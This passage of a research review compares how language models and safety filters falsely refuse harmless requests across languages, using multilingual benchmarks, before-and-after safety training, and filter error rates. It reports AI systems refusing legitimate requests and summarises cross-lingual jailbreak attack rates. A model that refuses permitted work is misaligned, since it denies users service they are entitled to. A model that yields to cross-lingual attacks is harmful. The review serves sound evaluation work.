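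The smallest version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, refused 61% of the English prompts, 16% of the Japanese, 8% of the French, 6% of the Chinese and 1% of the Italian. The paper suggests that models are more cautious in languages where their safety training is weaker. Llama 2's results hardly fit that explanation, because about 90% of its training text was English and English had by far the most refusals. One of the DeepSeek-R1 models fits better, refusing 9% of the English prompts and 17% of the Chinese.

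But the prompts in the seven languages are not translations of one another, so the English set may be harder. The same Llama 2 model refused only 6% of the English prompts before selection, a tenth of its refusal rate after selection. That change, from picking different harmless prompts in one language, is larger than most of the differences between languages in these studies.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a court might run on its own computers. It used French and German translations of prompts from OR-Bench, an English collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, with 200 prompts on each of five topics. Llama 3.1 refused 17% in French and 16% in German. Adding a prefix about a supreme court to each prompt raised the rates to 46% and 52%. For Apertus, another of the models, the prefix had a much weaker effect in German than in French.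 So two languages can have similar refusal rates when prompts lack context but different rates when context is added, and requests from real users usually include some.

Results for low-resource languages do not show a consistent pattern either. Neuwinger and colleagues tested harmless requests worded like harmful ones. The released Olmo model refused 6.5% of them in Amharic and 47.9% in Czech, while the released Llama model refused 25.0% in Amharic and 11.3% in Czech.

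*TukaBench* (2026) gave models harmless prompts in English and six African languages and sorted the replies into answers, refusals and "deflections", meaning replies that were off the point or incoherent. Models often refused close to half of the prompts overall, perhaps because they reacted to alarming words instead of the meaning of the sentence. The languages differed more clearly in deflections, which were more common in the African languages than in English. A study that counted only refusals would have missed much of the worse service in the African languages. However, deflections may come from a weak grasp of the language and not from safety training.

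RefusEU, a set of harmful questions that Krasnodębska and colleagues prepared, covers smaller European languages, but it measures whether models refuse harmful requests often enough, not whether they refuse harmless ones. Their evaluation instructions ask for scores from 1 to 5 on fluency and correctness for ordinary tasks such as rephrasing a text or wording a polite request. A refusal or a misunderstanding would lower the correctness score, so a low score doesn't show that the model refused.

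### Rewriting hate speech

Some harmless tasks require the user to include offensive text. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave models hateful posts and asked them to remove the abuse while keeping the meaning, as a forum moderator might. They tested nine models on three English collections, and five of the nine (GPT-4o mini and small versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen) on posts in French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. They used Phi-4, a Microsoft model, to judge the replies. They also counted a reply as a refusal if it did the job but added moral advice, so their refusal rates are higher than if they had counted only outright refusals.

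In English, refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% depending on the model and the collection. Among the other languages, Spanish had the most refusals, with more than 40% for Gemma 2, and Chinese had the fewest, with as little as 0.44% for GPT-4o mini. The posts in each language came from a different source, so Im and colleagues warn that they cannot separate the effect of language from that of the posts. They also left out low-resource languages.

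To apply the Chinese result, they then translated English posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them in Chinese, and translated the results back. On one English collection, false refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. The posts may have lost some meaning in translation. They averaged 0.35 in semantic similarity to the originals, on a scale where identical texts score about 1, but the paper gives no score for posts rewritten directly in English.

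Im and colleagues suspect that models refuse so little in Chinese because they often fail to recognise abuse in it. If so, switching to Chinese avoids false refusals for the same reason that cross-lingual attacks work, which is that safety training has less effect in the language used. A patch that made GPT-4o mini as strict in Chinese as in English would block attackers but could also bring back many of the false refusals. A low false-refusal rate can therefore be a side effect of weak safeguards, and a patch is most likely to affect users who have a low rate for that reason.

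### The Javanese student

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that, in low-resource languages, models both answer harmful requests and refuse legitimate ones. This claim, made in a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is far stronger than these tests support. In the paper's opening example, a Javanese-speaking student asks about the mass killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia and the system declines to help, while an English speaker who asks the same question gets a thoughtful answer. The paper cites *The Language Barrier* for this.

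*The Language Barrier* does not mention the student, even in its appendices. The study compared GPT-4's replies to malicious prompts in 19 languages. That comparison included no harmless questions, on history or any other subject, so it could not have revealed a false refusal. A separate test of general reasoning did use harmless questions, but the study ran it only on versions of Llama 2 and reported overall scores, not refusals. The position paper's first paragraph names GPT-5 as the model that produces ethnic slurs in Javanese, while a later passage names GPT-4. A study from 2024 could not have tested GPT-5.

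Lucas and colleagues also report that instruction-following fell to about 80% in low-resource languages, and they discuss this figure together with refusals of innocent local questions. The number is real but measures something else. *The Language Barrier* had GPT-4 sort the replies into three groups: harmful answers, refusals, and irrelevant replies that did neither. It then calculated

following rate = 1 − (irrelevant replies ÷ all replies).

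A refusal counts as following the instruction, because the model has understood the request and responded to it, so GPT-4 would have had a following rate of 100% in Javanese if it had refused every prompt. The actual rate was 79%, and 34% of the relevant replies were harmful. Out of 100 malicious prompts in Javanese, about 27 got a harmful answer, 52 got a refusal and 21 got an irrelevant reply. The irrelevant replies are failures of comprehension, and Javanese speakers with harmless questions probably got similarly poor service. GPT-4 should have refused the 27 prompts that got harmful answers.

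Something like the student's experience may well have happened. A question about mass killings contains many words that could trigger a badly calibrated safeguard, and the results from *TukaBench* and *LinguaSafe* make such a mistake plausible. This would be easy to test by putting the question to several models in Javanese, Indonesian and English, repeating it with different wordings, and having Javanese speakers read the replies. The position paper reports no such test, although it proposes that developers publish false-refusal rates for each language alongside attack success rates.

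## Experiments that compare models before and after safety training

A researcher can measure the effect of a training patch by sending a model the same harmless requests before and after training it to refuse more attacks. If some of the requests are in English, the experiment gives all four rates that the difference-in-differences measure needs. Neuwinger and colleagues at ETH Zurich did this in 60 languages with a prompt set called MSafeTemp, which they also used to test models in the form their developers released.

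### Harmful prompts and their harmless twins

Language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, which makes it hard to produce such prompts in large numbers in Yoruba or Welsh. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided these refusals by turning harmful English requests into templates. They had Google's Gemma 4 find the few words that made each request harmful, and replaced those words with labelled blanks. For example, one original request was for a message encouraging students to join in bullying a classmate. Its template is a request for a message encouraging some group to join in some activity against some person, which Gemma will translate.

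Gemma then writes full versions in the target language, with harmful words in the blanks to recreate an attack or harmless ones to make an ordinary request with nearly the same wording. An invented example of a harmless version is a message encouraging students to join in a welcome party for a classmate. Gemma writes each sentence from scratch because pasting words into the blanks would break the grammar of languages such as Zulu, where prefixes must agree with the noun. A third kind of prompt uses local groups, events or institutions from a "cultural card" that Gemma drew up for each language.

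A second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, checked the templates, translations and finished prompts. It sorted the acceptable harmless prompts into those that a model can safely answer in full and those that have a legitimate use but whose full answer would reveal something dangerous. Only refusals of prompts in the first group count as false refusals.

The prompts come in two collections. The first is based on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, and has about 216,000 prompts in 60 languages, all for testing. The second is based on 2,500 prompts from WildGuardMix, another English set, and has 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. Neuwinger and colleagues used 2,000 of the WildGuardMix originals for training and kept the other 500, with everything derived from them, for testing. Sixteen of the 60 test languages, including Zulu, Hausa, Basque, Irish, Welsh and Catalan, do not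 appear in the safety training.

### Where released models start

A safeguard version of GPT-OSS-120B classified the replies. Among the released models, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B was one of the hardest to attack, giving unsafe answers to at most 0.5% of translated harmful prompts. But it refused 32% of the harmless prompts from HarmBench and 45% of those from WildGuardMix. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B was just as hard to attack and refused only 3.5% and 17%, so a model can resist these attacks without refusing a third of their harmless counterparts. But when Neuwinger and colleagues wrapped the harmless HarmBench prompts in text of the kind attackers use to get around refusals, Qwen3.5-27B refused 31% of them and GPT-OSS-20B refused 56%.

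False refusals were often rarer in low-resource languages than in English. GPT-OSS refused 36.3% of the harmless HarmBench prompts in English, 27.5% in Yoruba, 20.4% in Zulu and 17.4% in Amharic. In Apertus 1.5, the newer version of a Swiss open model, the rate was 33.0% in English, 3.1% in Yoruba and zero in Hausa. Aziz and colleagues found the opposite with everyday requests, where Yoruba had the most refusals. The two studies used different models and prompts, and the ETH figures count only refusals on safety grounds.

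Apertus 1.5 was also much easier to attack in those languages, answering 15.5% of translated harmful prompts in Yoruba and 11.1% in Hausa, compared with 0.3% in English. Yoruba speakers got few false refusals largely because the model's safeguards were much weaker in Yoruba than in English. Im and colleagues suspected a similar explanation for Chinese.

### Three models before and after

Neuwinger and colleagues then trained several open models further. The results for three of them cover the full sequence from the released model, through supervised fine-tuning, to preference optimization with DPO. These three are the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 7B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the older Apertus 8B. Their developers had already given them safety training, so the experiment resembles a company patching a product.

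By weight, 10.5% of the fine-tuning signal came from refusals of harmful prompts, 16% from helpful answers to harmless prompts and 73.5% from general instructions. In the table, the attack and refusal figures come from the HarmBench prompts, and the last column shows the score on GSM8K, an English test of school mathematics.

| All figures in % | Harmful requests answered, average | Harmless requests refused, English | Harmless requests refused, 60-language average | Mathematics score |
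|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, as released | 21.5 | 10.3 | 2.7 | 83.0 |
| after fine-tuning | 4.3 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 75.6 |
| after DPO as well | 2.9 | 10.1 | 19.8 | 76.2 |
| Llama, as released | 15.9 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 84.0 |
| after fine-tuning | 1.7 | 6.4 | 14.1 | 67.9 |
| after DPO as well | 2.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 68.5 |
| Apertus, as released | 10.3 | 20.8 | 10.3 | 63.3 |
| after fine-tuning | 3.0 | 10.2 | 13.4 | 50.3 |
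| after DPO as well | 1.4 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 51.4 |

Olmo is the clearest case of a patch making service worse outside English. Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by four fifths, but the average false-refusal rate across 60 languages rose from 2.7% to 28.4%, while the English rate stayed at 10.3%. Sampling error can't explain the rise, since the 95% confidence interval for the 28.4% runs from 26.0% to 30.9%. False refusals therefore rose about 25.7 percentage points more for speakers of other languages than for English speakers. The average includes English, but this changes the result by only a few tenths of a point. DPO reduced the difference to about 17.3 points.

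In Llama, fine-tuning added a burden of 9.6 points, which DPO reduced to 1.4. Llama's average false-refusal rate on the harmless prompts from WildGuardMix fell from 7.4% to 6.8% after fine-tuning and to 2.6% after DPO. Olmo's rate rose on that set too, from 3.1% to 20.2% after fine-tuning, then fell to 13.7% after DPO.

The Apertus results show why one should look at the rates as well as the measure. After both stages, the formula gives an extra burden of 10.6 points, even though the average speaker got fewer false refusals than before. The average rate fell by 4.0 points and the English rate by 14.6. English speakers had started with twice as many false refusals as everyone else, and the training brought both groups to about 6%.

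All these prompts are close copies of harmful ones, so Olmo would refuse far less than 19.8% of what people ordinarily ask it.

The mathematics scores fell by between 7 and 16 points and hardly recovered. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect the quality of their general instruction data is to blame, and their other runs partly support this. When they trained an earlier stage of Llama, before its developer had taught it to follow instructions, on the safety data alone, the score stayed at 56%. The same experiment raised Olmo's score but lowered Apertus's. So the loss may come largely from replacing a developer's careful instruction training with a rougher version. Users are worse off whatever the cause, but the test is in English, so it doesn't show whether speakers of other languages lost more.

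### Why fine-tuning adds false refusals and DPO removes them

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to make each example answer more probable. For a prompt and an example answer, training reduces

loss = −log p(example answer).

This formula includes good refusals and good answers, but no refusals of harmless requests marked as mistakes. Without such examples to show where refusals stop being appropriate, the model may learn to refuse based on something superficial, such as a request's opening words. Neuwinger and colleagues noticed this danger in their own data, where short requests beginning with words like "write" or "explain" had almost always led to a refusal. They added about 25,000 short harmless requests to break the association. People who train classifier filters need harmless examples for the same reason.

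This may also explain why the damage occurred outside English. Olmo had already learned from its developer's English training to distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones, so the new refusal training could build on that distinction. It probably distinguished them less reliably in Estonian or Swahili, so training it to refuse certain requests could easily make it refuse harmless ones that looked similar. The experiment did not test this explanation.

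DPO works on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Let p be a probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under the model as it was when this stage began. For each pair, define

m = log [p(better) ÷ p₀(better)] − log [p(worse) ÷ p₀(worse)].

Training then reduces the loss −log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls when the better answer becomes more probable than it was at the start of training, or the worse one less probable. If the worse answer is a false refusal, training directly discourages it.

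The pairs came mostly from the fine-tuned model's own replies, which a judge labelled. The model wrote three replies to each harmful prompt. For each harmless prompt, it wrote two replies, plus a refusal that it was specifically instructed to give. A harmless prompt produced a pair whenever there was both a helpful answer and a refusal. A harmful prompt produced one only if the model had refused in some attempts and complied in others, and after fine-tuning it rarely complied. As a result, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus (91%) trained the model to prefer answering to refusing.

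DPO therefore lowered false refusals because of what was in the pairs, and different pairs could raise them. The pairs that Krasnodębska and colleagues prepared, for example, always favour the refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues found that a version of Llama trained on those pairs answered almost none of the harmful prompts that Deng and colleagues had collected, in any of ten languages. They did not report how many harmless requests it refused.

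DPO was also only a partial fix on other tests. On OR-Bench, where the ETH judge classified about 20% of the supposedly harmless English requests as harmful, DPO raised Olmo's refusals from 26.4% to 49.8%, close to the released model's 52.5%. Llama refused 4.6% as released, 35.7% after fine-tuning and 24.8% after DPO. English speakers therefore lost some service from Llama's training on this test, though they seemed to lose none on MSafeTemp prompts. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained an early stage of Apertus without any general instruction data, DPO barely changed the 60-language average, which went from 12.5% to 12.2%.

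### Which languages did worse

The averages hide large differences. The next table gives false-refusal rates for individual languages, before any of this training and after both stages.

| Harmless requests refused (%) | Apertus before | Apertus after | Olmo before | Olmo after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.8 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 43 other languages in the safety training, average | 11.4 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 22.1 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
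| 16 languages absent from it, average | 6.9 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 14.1 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Swahili | 7.1 | 10.5 | 0.3 | 45.1 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Yoruba | 0.0 | 27.3 | 0.6 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 14.7 |
| Amharic | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Zulu (absent) | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Basque (absent) | 3.4 | 12.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 10.7 |
| Irish (absent) | 3.5 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 27.1 | 0.0 | 14.8 |
| Welsh (absent) | 3.4 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 13.3 |
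| Catalan (absent) | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 12.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Galician (absent) | 11.7 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 4.3 |

Low-resource languages fared worse than English, though not all of them did, and the pattern differed between models. Averaged over the five African languages tested (Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu), the rate rose from 2.8% to 8.4% in Apertus, from 0.6% to 15.7% in Olmo and from 3.2% to 6.5% in Llama. The English rate fell in all three models. The difference-in-differences measure, which compares the change in these languages with the change in English, shows a gap of about 20 points in Apertus, 15 in Olmo and 4 in Llama.

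After DPO, Llama's false refusal rate recovered for speakers of large European languages but not for speakers of Irish. The overall average of 5.3%, which looks like a full recovery, obscures this difference. False refusals fell in French, German, Spanish and Russian. The highest rates, between 10.6% and 16.4%, were in Icelandic, Irish, Yoruba, Urdu, Welsh, Basque and Bengali, and five of these seven languages do not appear in the safety training.

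After safety training, Apertus and Llama gave several times as many false refusals in three European minority languages, Basque, Irish and Welsh, but fewer in two others, Catalan and Galician. Olmo gave more in all five. The safety training included none of these languages, but it did include Spanish and Portuguese, which are closely related to Catalan and Galician, and Catalan at least has plenty of digital text. In Apertus and Llama, then, being a minority language did not by itself predict more false refusals.

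Olmo did worse on average in the languages included in its safety training than in those left out, and 50 of the 59 languages other than English ended with a higher rate than English. The rate reached 43.6% in Estonian, 38.9% in Hungarian and 36.2% in Korean. Korean has plenty of digital text, so a lack of text cannot be the whole cause.

The released Olmo refused 0.6% of the harmless prompts in Amharic and 2.0% in Czech. The released Llama refused none in Amharic and 3.8% in Czech. These rates correct those given under "Tests of released models on harmless requests". The figures there (6.5% and 47.9% for Olmo, 25.0% and 11.3% for Llama) are attack success rates on harmful prompts with local details.

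Comparing these changes with the change in attack success in each language roughly shows what speakers gained in return. In Yoruba, the share of translated harmful prompts that Apertus answered fell from 26.7% to 1.2%, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose from zero to 27.3%. In Zulu, attack success fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%, but false refusals fell too. Both results are what one would expect from moving a threshold. The result was much better in Amharic, where attack success dropped from 31.8% to 1.3% and false refusals rose by only 4.3 points. Apertus could evidently already distinguish harmful Amharic prompts from their harmless counterparts, but had not consistently refused the harmful ones.

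A shortage of harmless examples might partly explain the bad result in Yoruba. The WildGuardMix collection has nearly as much harmful material in Yoruba as in English but less than half as much harmless material. But Amharic has slightly less harmless material than Yoruba, so the shortage can't be the full explanation.

Figures for single languages are also less reliable than the averages. Each is based on at most 200 original requests, and most of the averages include at least one language with fewer than 30 replies that the judge could score. After training, the figure is exactly 0% for Olmo in Amharic, Armenian and Georgian, and for Llama in Armenian, Georgian and Zulu. Some of these zeros may be due to a lack of usable replies.

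### Were the harmless prompts harmless?

Neuwinger and colleagues asked people with experience in AI safety or content moderation to each check the labels on 40 prompts in a language they spoke natively or fluently. The raters agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They called 19% of the harmless labels wrong, were unsure about 12% and skipped the rest. They often thought a softened or fictional version of a harmful request was still harmful. The researchers accept that their false-refusal rates may therefore be too high.

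The errors could also distort the comparison over time. Suppose a prompt labelled harmless actually asks for something harmful. If a model answers it before training and refuses it afterwards, the model has improved, but the test records a new false refusal. If 19% of the prompts were like this, they could in principle account for Olmo's entire 17-point rise.

They probably account for much less, because Llama and Apertus refused only about 6% of the same harmless prompts, yet ended with attack success rates at least as low as Olmo's. Olmo must therefore have refused many prompts that an equally safe model answers.

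A bias between languages is harder to rule out. The English and German raters each accepted 79 of 80 labels, counting harmful and harmless ones together, while raters in the other nine languages accepted 71%. If the labels are worse outside English, some of the apparent gap between English and other languages comes from the test. Each language had only one or two raters. All 11 languages were European except Chinese, so nobody has checked the labels in Yoruba, Swahili or Amharic.

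The results also depend on how the judge defines a refusal. A second judge rated a sample of 5,000 replies from Apertus and Llama and agreed on the direction of every change in false refusals, with both fine-tuning and DPO. But when Neuwinger and colleagues counted only complete refusals, most of the false refusals added by fine-tuning disappeared, because the fine-tuned models had mainly given partial or hedged answers. A person who asks about a medicine and gets a partial answer still receives worse service, though that is better than no answer. The sample did not include Olmo, the model with the largest rise.

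### Training a small part of the model

If fine-tuning does damage by changing too much of a model, a developer might avoid this by changing less. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained under 1% of each model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. They first looked for neurons that contributed strongly to refusals of harmful requests but not to answers to everyday ones. They then linked pairs of these neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if a change in the first altered the second. They call the resulting chains "safety pathways".

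The chains in English partly overlapped with those in other languages. When Miao and colleagues neutralized only the overlapping part in Llama 3.1, the average attack success rate rose from 31% to 53%, while neutralizing an equal number of random connections had almost no effect. They therefore trained only the neurons in the English chains, using harmful questions and safe replies in English and in translation. On the translated AdvBench prompts, Llama's attack success rate fell from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali and from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili. Its average scores across several languages in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed.

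On XSTest, an English test set with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, false refusals stayed close to their starting level in two of the three models. The rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma 2 and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3, or from about 4 prompts to 14. Miao and colleagues describe the refusals as low and comparable to the original models', which is fair for Gemma and Llama but understates the increase in Qwen3.

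They also counted refusals on MMMLU, a multilingual set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found rates below 0.6% in every model before and after safety training. Exam questions seldom resemble attacks, and the paper does not break down the results by language. They did not test harmless questions in Bengali or Swahili that sound dangerous, so the experiment can't show whether reducing attack success made service worse for speakers of those languages.

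Neuwinger and colleagues' fine-tuning cut Apertus's refusals on XSTest from 8.0% to 0.4%, but raised its average refusal rate on their own harmless prompts in 60 languages from 10.3% to 13.4%. Judged by XSTest alone, the patch would have seemed to make the model more helpful. The method of Miao and colleagues may well cause fewer refusals of harmless prompts than ordinary fine-tuning does, and testing it on matched harmless prompts in Yoruba or Welsh would be an easy way to find out.

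### Ten languages, but only harmful requests

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, compared six models with and without added defences in ten languages, including Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. The design is similar to a comparison before and after safety training, although neither defence involved retraining the model. One defence was an instruction to write an answer, label it safe or unsafe, and revise it if it was unsafe. The other was a small classifier that checks finished replies.

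The instruction helped strong models most. In Bengali, one attack got GPT-4o to give unsafe answers to 82% of harmful requests, and adding the instruction reduced that to about 25%. But the instruction could make a small version of Qwen 2.5 less safe, raising its rate of unsafe answers to plain harmful requests in English from 11.5% to about 27.5%. Safety tended to improve more in languages where it started lower, but it remained lower in those languages.

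All the requests in the study were harmful, in all ten languages, so it gives no false-refusal rates. The scoring could also hide poor service, because Atil and colleagues reported only the share of unsafe replies and left out those that their judge labelled invalid. The classifier's results are also of little use for judging service on ordinary requests. On replies to plain harmful requests from models it had not trained on, the best version was right only 55% of the time when it flagged a reply. But the acceptable replies it flagged were also responses to harmful requests, and many were presumably refusals. A user loses nothing when a filter blocks a refusal to explain bomb-making, but a filter with the same error rate on ordinary Telugu conversations would be unusable.

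## Tests of classifier filters

An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's reply before it reaches the user. In a language that it handles badly, either kind of filter may let harmful text through, or it may treat the language itself as a sign of harm and block ordinary messages. Which error occurs depends largely on the filter's training examples, and a patch meant to fix the first can cause the second.

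### When a script looks dangerous

The clearest documented case of the second error is HaloGuard, a pair of small open filters that check only requests. Its developers at Astroware AI describe the error in a technical report, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). In their preliminary tests, harmful prompts went undetected far more often once translated out of English. In an early design, they translated the harmful training examples into other languages but not the harmless ones. Every Chinese sentence in the training data was therefore harmful, and the filter learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence.

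A test made up only of attacks would not have revealed this, because a filter that flags all Chinese text catches every attack in Chinese. Any developer who responds to a Zulu attack by adding Zulu attacks to the training data, but no ordinary Zulu text, risks the same result.

To repair the filter, the developers wrote pairs of English prompts. Each pair had a harmful prompt and a harmless one on the same topic, which used much of the same vocabulary but had a legitimate purpose. For example, a question about committing arson might be paired with one about investigating it. The developers translated the pairs into 46 languages, including seven African ones, and added everyday harmless prompts. The collection has about 1.26 million prompts, 35% of them harmful.

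Translation was hardest in the languages where it was most needed. The models used for translation often refused to translate harmful prompts, and one refusal, in Swahili, passed the checks and entered the data labelled as a harmless prompt. Another model's Yoruba output often became repetitive text. An automatic check for whether translations kept the prompts' harmful intent rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that a manual review found accurate, so the developers switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

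### Hindi and Thai after the repair

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives error rates for both sizes of the repaired filter, by language group.

| All figures in % | Harmless flagged, small version | Harmful missed, small version | Harmless flagged, large version | Harmful missed, large version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| Arabic script | 22.9 | 2.0 | 17.8 | 2.6 |
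| European and Semitic | 16.2 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Indic | 68.5 | 5.8 | 60.7 | 9.3 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 8.7 | 52.6 | 12.0 |

The test probably covered fewer languages than the group names suggest. The overall averages are consistent with the test being PolyGuardPrompts, a set of about 29,000 examples in 17 languages that the developers also used. It includes only one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai.

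In the table of these results, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic do almost as well as English, and the European languages do better. The developers conclude that every other group does much worse than English, but they use an English false-alarm rate of 4.3% from a different set of tests. The table suggests that the repair removed most of the penalty for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic scripts. In Hindi and Thai, however, the small version flagged about two thirds of harmless prompts, 46 and 41 percentage points more than in English. The report gives no comparable rates for the early design, so we can't calculate how much the repair helped.

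A shortage of harmful training examples does not explain the false alarms in the Indic and Southeast Asian languages, although the developers blame it. In their breakdown, 28.7% of the Indic prompts and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian prompts are harmful, compared with 45.4% in English. But the shares are even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean together (25.4%) and for the European group (26.7%), and those languages have far fewer false alarms. The cause may instead be the translations or the underlying model's command of Hindi and Thai.

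Whatever the cause, the filter is too strict in these two languages and also misses more harmful prompts in them than in English. In terms of the earlier bell-curve example, the small version's error rates correspond to curves about 3.5 standard deviations apart in English but only 1.1 in Hindi.

The harmless prompts in PolyGuardPrompts are harder to classify than most of what people ask a chatbot, so an ordinary Hindi conversation would trigger fewer false alarms than these prompts do. Neither Hindi nor Thai is among the languages with the least digital text, and the table has no row for Zulu, Yoruba or any of the other African languages in the training data.

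### Filters that miss harm outside English

Most filters trained mainly on English have the opposite problem and miss more harmful prompts in other languages. In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate English prompts into nine languages spoken in Southeast Asia, including Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Chinese. OpenAI's moderation service detected 59.74% of the harmful prompts in English but only 29.4% in the other languages. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3, the rate fell from 58.78% to 49.63%.

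The harmless prompts in this test were everyday instructions from Alpaca. Shan and colleagues don't report how many of them each filter flagged, but this can be calculated from the precision, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful. Both filters flagged under 3% of the harmless prompts, with English and the other languages counted together. False alarms therefore did little harm to speakers of Khmer or Lao, though the filters also protected them less.

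A smaller version of Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion parameters, is an exception because it detected about 45% of harmful prompts both in English and in the other languages. But its precision was only 36%, which means that it also flagged about 46% of the harmless instructions and so barely distinguished them from harmful prompts. An unpatched filter can evidently over-block too, although this one's false alarms may have been just as common in English.

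Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, compared many more filters on PolyGuardPrompts, including their own, which they built at the Chinese company Ant Group. They report accuracy, precision and recall, the last being the share of harmful requests that a filter catches. These three figures imply that about 43% of the requests are harmful, which gives the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 ÷ precision − 1) × (0.43 ÷ 0.57).

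The next table applies this formula to several of their results and adds the averages from *HaloGuard 1.0*. All the figures cover 17 languages, including English.

| All figures in % | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 34.0 | 2.0 | 49.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58.1 | 2.0 | 72.3 |
| WildGuard | 64.0 | 1.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose setting | 75.1 | 2.7 | 84.1 |
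| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 87.1 | 8.5 | 87.8 |
| SingGuard 8B | 88.6 | 9.7 | 88.0 |
| HaloGuard, large version | 97.5 | 19.2 | 88.0 |
| HaloGuard, small version | 98.1 | 23.9 | 86.1 |

The first three filters flag few harmless requests but miss between a third and two thirds of the harmful ones. Bai and colleagues attribute this to under-flagging in languages other than English. WildGuard's results support that explanation, since its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.7% on the English collection from which PolyGuardPrompts was translated. SingGuard's score was nearly the same on both collections.

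The filters that catch more attacks also flag more harmless requests. The table compares different products, so it doesn't show how any one filter changes when its developer patches it. But it is consistent with the idea that a weak filter flags few harmless requests until someone strengthens it.

On the replies in PolyGuardPrompts, the same kind of calculation gives WildGuard a false-alarm rate of about 20%, ten times its rate on requests. WildGuard scored nearly as low on English replies, so the weakness seems to come from judging replies, or from the common interface through which Bai and colleagues ran every filter, rather than from handling other languages.

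### Making a filter stricter

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, shows the effect of a patch more directly because its two rows in the table are the same filter at different settings. It sorts requests into safe, unsafe and controversial, and blocks the controversial ones only in its strict setting. Switching from the loose setting to the strict one raised the share of harmful requests caught by 12 points and the share of harmless requests flagged by nearly 6 points, tripling the false alarms. If one request in a thousand were an attack, and real harmless requests were as hard to classify as the ones in the test, the strict setting would block about 480 more harmless requests for each extra attack it stopped. Bai and colleagues average over languages, so we don't know how the extra false alarms were distributed among them.

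Shan and colleagues compared ways to turn a general Southeast Asian language model into a filter, and one gave extreme results. It combined a small version of the model with NeMo, an Nvidia safety toolkit that needs no further training. This filter caught 89% of harmful prompts, far more than OpenAI's service or either version of Llama Guard, but its precision of 35% implies that it also flagged about 96% of the harmless ones. A company that tested it only on attacks might have installed it as a patch and blocked nearly all harmless requests.

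Retraining worked much better. Shan and colleagues fine-tuned a larger version of the same model on about 1,480 harmful and harmless prompts, each in all ten languages. The resulting filter, SEALGuard, caught 97% of harmful prompts, up from 15% before fine-tuning, and flagged about 0.6% of harmless ones, down from about 1%. So a patch can make a filter far better at stopping attacks in Khmer or Lao without blocking more harmless requests.

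This was an easy test, though, because the harmless prompts all came from Alpaca, the harmful ones came from other collections, and the training prompts came from the same collections as the test prompts. The filter could have learned to recognise the collections, or to tell everyday instructions from requests about crime. It did equally well on harmful prompts disguised with common attack techniques, but its training examples came from a pool that included such prompts. Shan and colleagues did not test it on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. HaloGuard was tested on such prompts and did badly in Hindi and Thai. Together, the two results suggest that a well-trained filter is less likely to wrongly block someone writing in Thai who asks for a recipe than one who asks about poisons in the home.

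### How F1 hides false alarms

Many papers on filters report only the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

An equivalent form shows what goes into it. If C is the number of harmful requests caught, M the number missed and A the number of false alarms, then

F1 = 2C ÷ (2C + M + A).

A missed attack and a false alarm lower F1 equally, so a filter can make up for blocking more harmless requests by catching more attacks. In the table above, SingGuard and the large version of HaloGuard both have an F1 of 88.0%, but HaloGuard flags about twice as many harmless requests. Qwen3Guard's strict setting has a higher F1 than its loose setting despite raising three times as many false alarms, so a developer who chose by F1 would pick the strict setting.

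The score also depends on what share of the test prompts are harmful. In PolyGuardPrompts that share is 43%, probably far higher than on a real service.

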